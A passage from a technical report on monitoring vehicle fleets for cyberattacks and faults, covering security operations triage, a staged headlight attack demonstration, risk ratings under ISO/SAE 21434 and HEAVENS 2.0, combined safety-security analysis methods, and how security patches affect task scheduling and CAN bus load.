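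A central component then filters the log messages by severity, on a scale from 0 (emergency) to 7 (debugging). It forwards the more severe ones and keeps the rest in a buffer, where new messages eventually overwrite the oldest. If an analyst asks for more detail, the component sends what remains in the buffer. If the request comes too late, the buffer may no longer hold the routine messages from just before the failure, which the analyst could have used to tell a bug from an intrusion.

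AUTOSAR, a widely used standard for vehicle software, offers other filters, such as one that forwards an event only after it has occurred several times. This suits a sensor with intermittent faults, but it could miss an attack that needs to succeed only once.

The remaining messages travel over an encrypted connection. The monitoring data have their own keys, so a compromised computer elsewhere in the truck cannot easily forge the data. When the truck has no reception, it stores the messages and may have to discard some if the storage fills up. Grimm suggests telling the analysts about any lost messages. A gap in the data can also have several causes, such as a tunnel or someone jamming the connection.

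### Triage, classification and handover

The messages arrive at a vehicle security operations centre (VSOC), which monitors a manufacturer's fleet for attacks and vulnerabilities. Security operations centres usually have three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 discards false alarms and rates the urgency of the rest. Tier 2 works out which systems an incident affects, compares it with known attacks and plans a response. Tier 3 handles the most critical cases and searches for new threats. Other specialists analyse malicious software or study what is known about attackers. Grimm's list of roles does not include a safety engineer.

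A driver's complaint about the same headlights goes instead through a dealer or hotline to safety and quality staff, who pass it to a technical department. Grimm proposes training the people who receive such reports to recognise possible cybersecurity problems and forward them to the VSOC. Otherwise, two records of one failure may remain in different departments until someone happens to compare the vehicle and the time.

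In Grimm's process, triage sorts relevant information into weaknesses, which go to vulnerability handling, and events, which go to incident handling. One finding can be both. At this stage, the analysts need to know only whether there is an incident and how to respond. They can look for the root cause afterwards.

If the analysts conclude that there is no incident, they close and archive the case and notify the stakeholders. If headlight software crashed because of an ordinary bug, this notice would have to serve as the handover to the safety team, which may then need to rate the hazard again. Without a handover, people can easily dismiss a fault as harmless because it was not an attack. The notice should include the software version, the driving context and the explanations the analysts have already excluded.

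### The knowledge graph and the headlight demonstration

To classify an alert, an analyst has to know what the computer that raised it does in that particular vehicle. Grimm stores this information in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the relationships between them. The graph links an alert to a computer, the computer to its software, the software to a vehicle function, and the function to its threat analysis. It can also hold the driving context, known vulnerabilities, dealer reports and earlier incidents. An analyst can start from an alert and find the worst damage scenario it might belong to. Grimm leaves extending the graph to functional safety for future work.

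The demonstration used one miniature truck and two simulated vehicles. Grimm staged an attack on the truck in three steps:

1. A manipulated version of the dashboard software reached the truck with an over-the-air update.
2. The dashboard software connected to the attacker through a public relay server. It used encrypted web traffic, which an entertainment system normally needs anyway.
3. From the dashboard computer, the attacker sent a crafted message to the headlight software. The message exploited a real flaw in a communication library, which the library's maker has since corrected, and the headlight program crashed.

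The intrusion detection system raised critical alerts when the downloaded attack program ran. The graph showed that the truck was moving in the dark and that an attack path through the same computer led to the headlights, with the highest risk value of 5. The analyst then also requested less severe messages from the truck, which included further alerts about the dashboard software contacting an outside address. Network records confirmed frequent connections to two addresses at a cloud provider that, for the demonstration, the manufacturer did not use. When the analyst found that the headlight program had ended unexpectedly, they assumed an incident and cut the truck's outside connection.

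The crash was the most ambiguous evidence, because a programming error could also have caused it. The case for an attack depended on the downloaded program and the outside connections. Without these traces, the analyst would have found it much harder to rule out a bug.

Grimm had written a detection rule for the start of this attack, so the demonstration cannot show how well the system would detect an unexpected one. It included only one staged attack and no ordinary crash, so it also cannot show how often analysts would confuse an attack with a crash. Grimm acknowledges that measuring the graph's benefit would require an operational tool and a long-term study. Manufacturers may also lack the digital design models and threat analyses that the graph needs.

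Known vulnerabilities are also weak evidence of an attack. A scan of the 35 software components in the demonstration found 2,938 known weaknesses, 140 of them of high severity. With so many, an analyst may well find one that could explain a crash, even if nobody exploited it.

### Which sources companies use

Most companies do not yet use the vehicle data that this kind of analysis needs. The industry survey that Grimm cites asked which sources organisations used for cybersecurity monitoring in 2024, and respondents could name several:

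| Source | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability databases | 68% |
| Suppliers | 52% |
| Scans of source code or compiled programs | 38% |
| Open sources | 37% |
| Development documents | 34% |
| Closed communities | 29% |
| Field returns and quality reports | 25% |
| In-vehicle data | 24% |

The most common data sources can reveal that a flaw exists, but not whether it caused a particular failure, such as a headlight going out. Only about a quarter of respondents used field returns and quality reports, where a safety team would look first. In the 2023 survey, 19 percent of respondents used in-vehicle data, and organisations that rated their own cybersecurity work as very mature used it about twice as often.

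### BMW's automated-driving fleet

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind it and gives the example of a dedicated team that analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. In such a manoeuvre, a vehicle that cannot safely continue brings itself to a low-risk condition, typically a standstill. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a section of road, predefined criteria require an immediate shutdown of the function there. Werling and colleagues say they chose their examples for clarity, at some cost in realism, so BMW's actual procedure may differ.

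This kind of monitoring starts from the vehicle's behaviour, so nobody has to settle on a cause before acting. New road markings, a defect that appears only in cold weather, or a person jamming satellite navigation could each produce a cluster. Switching the function off in that area would limit the harm in each case. The framework also treats faults and performance limitations together, partly because a driver who is not watching the road is a poor fallback for either.

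Searching for clusters by place would not reveal every attack. Someone who gets into a manufacturer's servers could affect cars that are far apart and share only a software version or a type of user account. Grimm discusses a 2025 example in which security researchers took over an administrator's account on a Subaru web portal. They could assign themselves to any car and then unlock it, start it and retrieve its past movements. A command from a newly assigned account might look normal in a single car, but a burst of new accounts across the fleet would stand out. Grimm worked through this case on paper and did not test it.

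### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with the number of vehicles, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that each of one million cars raises one false alarm every 1,000 days, and that attackers compromise ten cars a day, of which the system detects 90 percent:

- False alarms: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 a day
- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9 a day
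- Share of alarms that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9 percent

An analyst would have to examine about 112 alarms to find one attack. At ten minutes per alarm, triage would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Halving the false alarms would nearly double the share of alarms that are true, while detecting all ten attacks would barely change it.

"False" here means only that there was no attack. If dangerous defects caused 50 of the 1,000 false alarms, the security team could correctly rule out an attack in all 50, and the manufacturer would still miss 50 safety findings a day.

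Comparing vehicles can help. Suppose all nine detected attacks hit cars with the same software version, which is installed on 10,000 cars. This version would normally produce ten false alarms a day, so the total would rise to about 19. If false alarms occur independently, chance alone would produce 19 or more on fewer than one day in a hundred. But in a fleet with 100 such versions, at least one would reach 19 by chance on about half of all days. Timing would be stronger evidence, because nine alarms from one version within an hour would almost never be a coincidence. Even then, the analysts would know only that something real had happened to those cars, because a faulty update could cause the same burst as an attack.

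### Joint or separate monitoring

In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020), Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues called for monitoring components that provide reliable information about a vehicle's safety, reliability and security, but warned that these would produce so much data that developers would struggle to find what mattered. Grimm cites Piątek's 2022 proposal to handle cybersecurity incidents together with incidents caused by inadequate design. Grimm suggests detecting abnormal behaviour without assuming a cause, and only then attributing it to an attack, a fault or a design insufficiency. This remains future work, and Grimm considers the area little studied.

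The main argument for joint monitoring is that each team has information the other lacks, and sharing it could save weeks of investigation. A security analyst might learn from repair records that a suspicious pattern began with a bad batch of sensors. A safety engineer might learn from login records that someone had opened a diagnostic session on every "defective" control unit the night before it failed.

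Confidentiality is a serious objection, because details of an uncorrected vulnerability would help an attacker and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Groups where companies exchange attack data, such as the industry's Auto-ISAC, restrict access for this reason. Grimm also notes that access control is less established in graph databases than in relational ones, which store data in tables.

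Reporting deadlines also differ. Manufacturers have days to report a safety defect in the United States, but up to a year to report monitoring results under Regulation 155. A shared case file would need a clear record of who determined what, and when. The two teams also have different skills. An analyst who can recognise a disguised network connection may not know how a brake controller behaves at low voltage.

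These objections apply more to how a case is handled later than to the first look at the data. A manufacturer could give both teams the driving context, fault codes and software versions, leave the cause open during triage, and share details of how to exploit a flaw only with the VSOC. Grimm already proposes a process for deciding who may see which parts of a threat analysis. Researchers would have to test whether this reduces misclassification by giving analysts a single set of field data that mixes attacks, defects and design insufficiencies, without telling them which is which.

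## Rechecking the hazard and threat analyses after a field finding

After triage, engineers compare the finding with the hazard analysis and the threat analysis, which record what the designers expected. One finding can contradict both. A new vulnerability requires the manufacturer to update only the threat analysis, so the manufacturer needs its own procedure for carrying a correction from one analysis to the other.

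### Matching the entries

Both analyses examine the same item, so many of their entries describe the same event. *SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) outlines a way to match them. Cybersecurity experts pick out the damage scenarios they think affect safety, then work with safety experts to compare them with the hazardous events. If a damage scenario matches a hazardous event, the safety team's catalogue of driving situations can make the scenario more precise. Some damage scenarios have no matching hazardous event because only a deliberate attack would cause the harm.

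For adaptive headlights, matching entries could look like this:

| Hazard analysis | Threat analysis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in a driving situation | Damage scenario | The headlamps go out during night driving |
| Malfunction | Threat scenario | The light sensor wrongly reports daylight, or someone forges its signal |
| Safety goal | Protected asset | The lamps must not go out unintentionally at night, so the signals that control them need protection |
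| Safety mechanism | Attack target | A check compares the sensor's value with the time of day |

Entries in the hazard and threat analyses rarely match one to one. In Grimm's threat analysis of the headlights, five attack paths lead to the lamps going out, and two others leave them stuck on whichever beam was in use.

Matching a field finding to the listed hazards can also expose gaps in the analysis. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) lists two hazards for a similar headlamp system. Lamps going out at night are rated ASIL C, and an unintended low beam with no oncoming traffic is rated ASIL A. A beam stuck on low matches the ASIL A hazard, but a beam stuck on high, which blinds oncoming drivers, matches neither. The list only illustrates a method and may be deliberately short, but in a real project the safety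 team would have to add the missing hazard.

### Updating the entries

Grimm distinguishes four cases in which a finding changes the threat analysis:

- A new weakness lies on a known attack path. The analysts revise the path's feasibility and risk value.
- A new weakness lies on no known path. They have overlooked a threat and must add it.
- An incident matches a known damage scenario. They revise its impact rating.
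- An incident matches no known damage scenario. They add one, and perhaps a new threat scenario as well.

A supplier's finding may concern only one chip or software library. Grimm expects manufacturers to keep threat analyses at several levels of detail, because a single diagram cannot describe a whole vehicle. Engineers must then trace the finding from the component to the vehicle function before they can match it to a hazard.

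For each entry that changes in the threat analysis, the safety engineers can look up its counterpart in the hazard analysis. They need to check whether the severity, exposure and controllability ratings still hold, whether the safety mechanism would still work, and whether the finding disproves an assumption about separation between components.

Many of these assumptions belong to the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) worked through an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. They found that the hazards remain the same when attackers are considered, but that the likelihood of a hazard leading to an accident may change. They recommend that the safety case explicitly describe the assumed attackers and their resources, and that it cover the future,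 because protective measures weaken as attackers become more capable. A field team with such a safety case can see which claim a new exploit contradicts.

### The headlight calculation

One of Grimm's attack paths starts at the car's Bluetooth connection:

1. The attacker breaks into the dashboard computer over Bluetooth.
2. Another vulnerability gives the attacker more extensive rights on that computer.
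3. The attacker runs malicious code there.
4. The code defeats the message filter in the gateway.
5. A forged command switches the headlamps off.

Grimm rates the feasibility of this path as very low and the impact of losing the headlamps at night as severe. The resulting risk value is 2.

Now suppose that someone publishes a working exploit for the path. HEAVENS 2.0, a threat analysis method that Lautenbach developed with two colleagues, shows how the feasibility could change. Analysts score four parameters from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack, and divide the total by 12. A result below 0.30 is very low, below 0.60 low, below 0.80 medium, and anything higher is high. With illustrative scores:

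| Parameter | Before the exploit | After the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert: 1 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the item | Sensitive: 1 | Public: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Small: 0 | Small: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 1 | Standard: 3 |
| Total ÷ 12 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium |

The window of opportunity stays small because the attacker still has to be within Bluetooth range. Even if the exploit required no skill, the result would be 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, which is still medium.

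To obtain the risk values in this example, Grimm followed the sample calculation in ISO/SAE 21434. The HEAVENS 2.0 matrix gives higher values for the same ratings:

| Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium |
| Impact | Severe | Severe |
| Risk value, ISO/SAE 21434 example | 2 | 4 |
| Risk value, HEAVENS 2.0 | 3 | 5 |
| ASIL, from Dantas and Nigam | C | C |

The risk value rises by two in both methods, but the methods use different scales, so a manufacturer who reads a supplier's 3 on the wrong scale would misunderstand the risk. The two companies need to exchange the feasibility and impact ratings as well.

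The exploit also affects the neighbouring paths. One starts with the same three steps but bypasses the gateway and forges the light sensor's signal. Grimm rates its feasibility as low, with a risk value of 3. This path cannot be harder to carry out than the longer one, so its feasibility must now be at least medium and its risk value at least 4. A third Bluetooth path, which floods the network and leaves the beam stuck, would keep its risk value of 2 at medium feasibility because its impact is only moderate.

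An analyst who records only the highest value for each threat scenario might notice no change, because an attacker could already send the forged "off" command over the cellular connection, and Grimm gives that path a 4. But if the manufacturer had secured the cellular connection and accepted the Bluetooth risk because it was only 2, the exploit would undermine that decision.

The ASIL stays the same because none of its three ratings has changed. Losing the headlamps is as dangerous as before, people drive at night as often, and drivers can react just as well. Leaving the ASIL at C is defensible, because developing the lamp controller to stricter requirements would not secure the Bluetooth connection. But a safety team that looks only for changes in the ASIL would conclude that the exploit is not its concern.

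### Attackers can choose rare situations

Suppose that losing the headlamps in an unlit, winding tunnel could kill someone (S3), that cars are very rarely in such a tunnel (E1), and that most drivers could still stop safely (C2). Compared with an ASIL D event, the low exposure lowers the rating by three levels, and the better controllability lowers it by one more. The hazardous event therefore needs no ASIL, although the harm is just as severe.

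This is reasonable for random faults. If a car spends one minute in 10,000 in such tunnels, a fault that occurs once in a million hours will occur there about once in 10 billion hours. Malicious code, however, can wait for a tunnel, which would take about 83 days in a car that drives two hours a day if each passage lasts a minute. With the exposure set to E4, as if the situation were common, the same event would get ASIL C. ISO 26262 does not provide for such a rating, but calculating it can help find hazards that engineers dismissed only because the situation was rare.

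Analysts should therefore not derive the impact of an attack from the ASIL. Grimm writes that the ASIL classification determines the impact rating of threats with safety implications. In the tunnel case, this would rate a potentially fatal attack as having little or no safety impact. Analysts can avoid this error by taking the severity rating directly from the hazard analysis.

Wolschke and colleagues instead specify the situation as a precondition of each attack. In one of their examples, a self-driving car fails to warn its driver about road works. They rate the failure S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C, and their test attack begins as the car approaches the site. Not every attacker can control the timing this closely. Someone who must stand beside the road with a transmitter, for example, can choose the place but has to wait for a suitable car.

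### Attacks can cause several failures together

Safety engineers often rely on two things not failing at once. Suppose a lamp controller fails in one car in 10,000 per year, and so does the backup that turns the lamps on again. If the failures are independent, a car has a 1 in 100 million chance of having both in the same year. Now suppose an attacker who controls the gateway can disable both, and succeeds in one car in 100,000 per year. A car is then about 1,000 times as likely to lose both, although neither component has become less reliable.

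The assumption can also affect how strictly engineers develop the components. ISO 26262 lets them meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements developed to ASIL B if the elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers already look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply. An attacker who moves from one computer to another can create a new shared cause. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security considerations are likely to challenge the effectiveness and independence of safety barriers.

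Duplicating a component gives little protection against an attacker if both copies run the same software, because they share its vulnerabilities. Dantas and Nigam therefore distinguish designs with two identical channels from designs with two different implementations, and record the independence assumptions of each. Different implementations help less if both accept commands from the same gateway.

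A controllability rating may also treat the driver as a backup, assuming that the driver sees a warning and slows down. On the Bluetooth path, the attacker already controls the dashboard computer and might be able to suppress the warning. If the safety team had relied on that warning, it would have to reconsider the rating, and the ASIL could change after all.

### One attack can reach a whole fleet

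Neither the risk value nor the ASIL includes the number of vehicles that could suffer the same harm at once. The feasibility rating may be higher if an attacker can reach a car remotely, but it still measures only how easy the attack is.

After the exploit, the Bluetooth path and its cellular counterpart both have a risk value of 4. Someone with a Bluetooth transmitter in a car park might reach 20 cars in an evening. If an attacker could send the same command through a compromised server to 500,000 cars, and 5 percent of them were driving in the dark, 25,000 cars would lose their headlamps at once. A manufacturer that ranks its work by risk value alone would treat the two paths as equally urgent. It could avoid this by recording the number of reachable vehicles beside each risk value.

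### When a safety finding changes the threat analysis

A field failure can also make the threat analysis out of date, even if no attacker caused it. Suppose a light sensor gets stuck on "daylight" and the headlamps go out at dusk. A check against the clock should have detected the fault, but its designers made it too tolerant around sunset. The safety team would treat this as a weak safety mechanism. The security team may have relied on the same check when it rated the feasibility of forging the sensor's signal over Bluetooth as low. Without the check, the feasibility could rise to medium and the risk value from 3 to 4.

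Such dependencies are easier to find if someone has written them down. Wolschke and colleagues describe test attacks for which the tester lists the protective measures that should stop the attack, which may include safety measures that serve as a fallback where no security measure exists. When a safety mechanism proves weaker than expected, engineers can search the lists for every attack it was supposed to stop.

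A safety mechanism can also be too sensitive. If a control unit shuts down after a few missing messages, an attacker can learn from field reports of needless shutdowns how little interference is needed to cause one. Dantas and Nigam's design tool includes rules for finding safety mechanisms that attackers could target in this way. A safety finding had consequences for security in the case of the EC80, where random noise in the field led NMFTA to revise its assessment of the trailer link.

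### Combined analysis methods

Engineers can combine the hazard and threat analyses from the start instead of matching them afterwards. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) reviews seven methods that do this. Five are sequential, usually beginning with safety, and the other two have no fixed order.

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) developed SAHARA, a sequential method for cars. Engineers first carry out the hazard analysis as usual, then search for threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose six categories include spoofing, tampering and denial of service. They rate each threat by the resources and know-how it requires and by its criticality, and derive a security level from the three ratings. Threats with a criticality above 2 may violate a safety goal, so the engineers also consider them in the safety analysis.

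A published headlight exploit would reduce the resources and know-how needed for an attack, so it could change the threat's security level, but it would not change the threat's criticality. If the threat was critical enough, the safety team would have known about it since the design phase, no matter how difficult the attack was to carry out at the time.

FMVEA analyzes failures and attacks together rather than in sequence. It extends failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each component of a system could fail. FMVEA adds how someone could attack each component and lists both the failures and the attacks in one table. The risk number is severity multiplied by probability. For an attack, the probability is the sum of ratings for the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how reachable the system is, and how unusual it is.

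Other methods extend fault trees, which show how smaller failures combine into a larger one. If an attack could also cause one of the failures, engineers attach an attack tree to it with an "or" gate. In the headlight example, either a broken sensor or a forged signal would lead to "controller receives false daylight reading". One version calculates a probability for combinations of faults and a separate rating for combinations of attacks. If a combination includes both faults and attacks, it keeps the two figures separate.

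System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as control problems. Engineers draw each controller with its commands and feedback and look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, such as "lamps off" in a car driving in the dark. They then look for what could cause those commands. A broken light sensor and a forged signal give the controller the same false feedback, so engineers find both in the same analysis. An extension, STPA-Sec, explicitly includes attacks.

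STPA has no step for rating risk. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) therefore uses it to complement the hazard analysis and feeds the STPA results into the ISO 26262 process. After a headlight exploit, STPA could help engineers find other causes of the same dangerous command, but they would still need separate schemes to rate the hazards and the threats.

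Most of the seven methods that Chockalingam and colleagues reviewed also don't cover the decision a field team has to make. All seven identify risks and five analyse them, but only one compares the results with criteria for deciding what to do. The review predates ISO/SAE 21434. Four years after the review, Schwarzl, Marko and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and security co-engineering for highly automated vehicles*, still found no well-defined and officially accepted way to combine the two disciplines' work.

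### What the case studies found

Wolschke and colleagues give the most detailed numbers. They analyzed an automated car that receives warnings from roadside equipment and a car that its owner opens with a smartphone. For each function, they considered eight kinds of failure, such as "too late" or "inverted", and rated the results. They then combined each safety goal with possible types of attack. To find omissions, they went through a library of threats and, for each one, either wrote an attack or justified leaving it out.

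| | Roadside warnings | Smartphone key |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 3 | 2 |
| Ratings | 29 | 20 |
| Ratings with an ASIL | 19 | 8 |
| Safety goals | 6 | 4 |
| Attacks described | 23 | 27 affecting safety, 2 affecting privacy |

Several of the attacks would work despite encryption and authentication. For example, an attacker could record a genuine warning and replay it elsewhere. The smartphone key had fewer than half as many ratings with an ASIL but slightly more attacks, so a short hazard list does not mean there is little to attack. The team described the attacks but did not carry them out, so the counts show how many attacks the method can generate, not how many would succeed. The team also had no comparison group of engineers working separately on the same systems.

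The smartphone key's privacy attacks remained separate from its safety-critical ones. In the roadside case, however, one safety goal, rated ASIL A, is to prevent someone from building profiles from the warnings. Profiling harms privacy, and an ASIL does not measure that kind of harm.

Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018), in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, studied cooperating transport vehicles for an underground mine, some of which an operator could control from above ground. They first did a preliminary hazard analysis under IEC 62061, a machinery safety standard. They then extended the system's description to include people who might misuse or sabotage it, and repeated the analysis. The second analysis revealed new hazards and new ways for the system to enter a dangerous state.

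The paper gives no count of the additional hazards, and an analysis with a wider scope can be expected to find more. The result still shows that the narrower scope omitted real dangers. The paper rates the new hazards with the machinery standard's scheme, which includes the frequency and probability of a hazardous event. The ASIL has no such rating for attacks, so carmakers could not adopt this step unchanged.

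STPA-Sec did less well in a trial on a hybrid vehicle's battery management system, where researchers found several limitations and proposed changes. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, consider the method most useful in the concept phase but insufficient on its own. This makes it less suited to field work, which often begins with a specific flaw in finished software.

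These case studies support the claim that analyzing safety and security together reveals more dangers during design. However, none of them began with a finding from vehicles in use, and they do not measure how quickly or accurately teams can recheck an analysis years later.

### The case against a single rating

In a workshop using a combined method such as SAHARA, safety and security engineers work together with shared terms, whereas separate analyses tend to become inconsistent as each team updates its own documents. In *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements* (1999), Eames and Moffett studied an air traffic control system and identified different system models and document structures as obstacles to integrating safety and security.

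But a merged number can hide what the teams disagree about, such as the probability of an attack. Johnson and Kelly argue that a single measure discards too much information about uncertainty. In FMVEA, a severity of 4 and a probability of 5 give a risk number of 20, and so do a severity of 2 and a probability of 10.

Averaging can have a similar effect. HEAVENS 2.0, as Grimm describes it, averages scores from 0 to 100 for safety, operational, financial and privacy harm and divides the result by 100. A damage scenario with the maximum safety score and no other harm gets 0.25, which counts only as major because severe begins at 0.45. Losing the headlamps would reach 0.50, and so count as severe, if the analysts also gave it the maximum operational score. A safety engineer would hardly accept a lower rating for a potentially fatal event just because it causes no financial loss.

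Hänninen and colleagues raise a different objection, that extensive harmonisation may invalidate activities the existing standards require, so a manufacturer could not use it until the standards changed. They recommend recording whether each hazard came from the ordinary safety analysis, security work or the extended analysis, so that engineers can choose suitable measures.

Time and staff are also limited. Johnson and Kelly note that SAHARA requires many participants with the right skills, while security teams are often small and cannot attend every meeting. It is also unclear how to add new threat information during operation without re-evaluating the whole system. Several major security patches may appear before such an evaluation is finished.

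Johnson and Kelly propose independent co-assurance. Each team keeps its own experts, methods and ratings, but both build their arguments on a similar set of principles and exchange information about risks at agreed synchronisation points. The teams compare their reasons for being confident in their conclusions, as well as their lists of hazards and damage scenarios. They present the framework as a candidate solution and discuss projected outcomes, so its benefits remain to be measured.

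Some findings would not justify a full exchange between the safety and security teams. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, propose a quick check that shows engineers early in development how a design choice in one discipline may affect the other. A field team could use a similar check to decide which findings need both teams.

A headlight exploit found in the field would clearly require rechecking both analyses. The security team could record that the risk value had risen from 2 to 4, while the safety team recorded that the ASIL was still C but that the lamp controller and its backup were no longer independent. If the security team thought an attack on both the controller and its backup was feasible and the safety team did not, the record would show both assessments and the evidence for each.

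## How a security fix can violate a safety requirement

A patch can close a vulnerability and still make the vehicle more dangerous. It may use processor time that the braking software needs, or reject a message that an emergency function depends on. This can happen because the patched software shares processors, networks and memory with functions that have safety goals.

### Four relations between safety and security

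Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, distinguish four relations, which they credit to an earlier survey by Kriaa and colleagues:

| Relation | Meaning | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | Safety depends on security, or the reverse | Automatic braking is safe only if nobody can forge the radar's messages |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | The EC80 update filtered electrical noise and removed flaws that an attacker could use |
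| Antagonism (conflict) | Requirements or measures work against each other | Locked doors keep thieves out, but hinder rescuers after a crash |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypting the phone contacts on a separate entertainment computer does not affect the brakes |

The same security measure can affect safety differently in different situations. For example, a check for forged brake messages may also delay genuine ones. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) describes a case study in which the same events interacted very differently from one scenario to another. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a patch found harmless in one vehicle will be harmless in every other.

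*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025) reviewed 213 publications and found that they concentrate on harmful interactions between safety and security and barely analyse synergies. They also examine how security affects safety much more often than the reverse. The long list of known conflicts therefore partly reflects what researchers looked for, and does not show that most security fixes cause a conflict.

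Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods for modelling safety and security together and found none with its own notation or metrics for interactions between the two. In some of them, an analyst can represent a conflict with a logical "not", for example when a locked door contributes to one danger and a door that is not locked contributes to another. Such a model shows that two requirements conflict, but it doesn't show how many milliseconds of delay a brake can tolerate.

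*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* groups common conflicts by stage of development and deployment. For a patch to a finished vehicle, starting from what the patch changes is more useful.

### Added execution time

A control unit usually runs many tasks on one processor. A scheduler starts most of them at fixed intervals and lets urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones. A task's worst-case execution time is the longest it could take on that processor without interruptions. Engineers estimate it by analysing the program, measuring it on the hardware, or both.

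A task's deadline applies to its response time, which runs from the moment the task becomes ready until it finishes and includes every interruption. A patch to an urgent task can therefore make a less urgent task miss its deadline, even if the less urgent task's code is unchanged.

For independent tasks with fixed priorities on one processor, the worst-case response time is:

R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

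C is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every higher-priority task, each with its period Tⱼ and worst-case execution time Cⱼ. The brackets round up to a whole number, which is the most times each higher-priority task can start before this one finishes. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with R = C and repeat the calculation until R stops changing.

In an illustrative brake controller, the brake task needs 3 ms and has a deadline of 6 ms. A communication task with a higher priority runs every 5 ms and needs 1 ms. A security patch makes the communication task check incoming messages cryptographically, which lengthens it to 2.5 ms. The brake task's old response time was 4 ms, so simply adding the extra 1.5 ms predicts 5.5 ms, within the deadline. The formula gives a different result:

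| Calculation | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| First pass | 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 ms | 3 + 1 × 2.5 = 5.5 ms |
| Second pass | 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 ms | 3 + 2 × 2.5 = 8 ms |
| Third pass | Not needed | 3 + 2 × 2.5 = 8 ms |

After the patch, the communication task runs until 2.5 ms. The brake task then starts, but it still has 0.5 ms of work left when the communication task interrupts it at 5 ms. The brake task resumes at 7.5 ms and finishes at 8 ms, 2 ms too late.

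If the brake task runs every 10 ms, the two tasks use 50 percent of the processor's time before the patch and 80 percent after it, so an engineer who checked only the load would see no problem. A small increase in the communication task's execution time can also make the brake task's response time jump. If the communication task took 2 ms, the brake task would finish after 5 ms, just before the next interruption. If it took 2.01 ms, that interruption would delay the brake task, which would finish after 7.02 ms.

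The worst case is when both tasks become ready at the same moment. If the brake task always starts 3 ms after the communication task, it finishes in 5.5 ms every time, which happens to be the figure from simple addition. A test with that offset would pass, but a car in which both tasks start together would miss every braking deadline.

Many real patches are much shorter. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) describes fixes for seven published vulnerabilities in FreeRTOS and Zephyr, two operating systems for small controllers. The fixes were applied by hotpatching, which adds corrected code to a running system without a restart. The corrected functions took between 6 and 208 microseconds, 3.5 to 7 microseconds longer than with an ordinary fix. These differences include only the time added by hotpatching, not the time added by the security check itself.

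An extra 4 microseconds per call matters little if a function runs once per cycle. But if a task with a 500-microsecond deadline calls the function 100 times, the delays add up to 400 microseconds.

Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reserving time in each task when they build the original software. The task idles for that time until a patch uses it. In the example above, a reserve of 1 ms would lengthen the communication task to 2 ms and the brake task's response time to 5 ms from the start. A later patch could use that millisecond without delaying the brake task further, but the 1.5 ms patch would not fit. The method also depends on correct estimates of worst-case execution times, and the reserve uses processor capacity even if no patch ever arrives.

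Liu and colleagues warn that if the patched code finishes much earlier than the old code, other tasks or systems may behave unexpectedly. They advise developers to add a delay in such cases.

Missing a deadline is not always dangerous. Engineers call a control system weakly hard if it can tolerate a limited number of misses within a given number of cycles. *REPOSE* (2026) presents a way to fit security operations into such systems by calculating how much control delay the systems can tolerate. The method notifies an administrator when the operations do not fit. This tolerance would not help the brake controller if both tasks always started together, because the controller would then miss every deadline.

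### Network load and message delay

A sender can show that a message is genuine by attaching a message authentication code, a short checksum that only a holder of the secret key can calculate. The original CAN protocol allows only eight bytes of data per message. If the code takes four bytes and a counter to detect replayed messages takes one, a message that used all eight bytes needs thirteen, and the sender has to split it in two.

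On a network that carries 500,000 bits per second, an eight-byte message takes up to 0.27 ms and a five-byte message up to 0.21 ms. Sending twenty eight-byte messages every 10 ms would use up to 54 percent of the network's capacity. If a patch authenticates ten of them by adding a five-byte message for each, the maximum load rises to 75 percent. If it authenticates all twenty, the maximum load rises to 96 percent, and two more eight-byte messages every 10 ms would then raise it above the network's capacity.

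The delay falls mainly on the lowest-priority messages, because CAN sends more urgent ones first. If all the messages become ready together, the last one arrives after up to 5.4 ms without authentication and up to 9.6 ms with it. That message may be unrelated to the vulnerability. CAN FD, a later version of the protocol, fits more data into each message (64 bytes), but a patch cannot add CAN FD to control units whose hardware does not support it.

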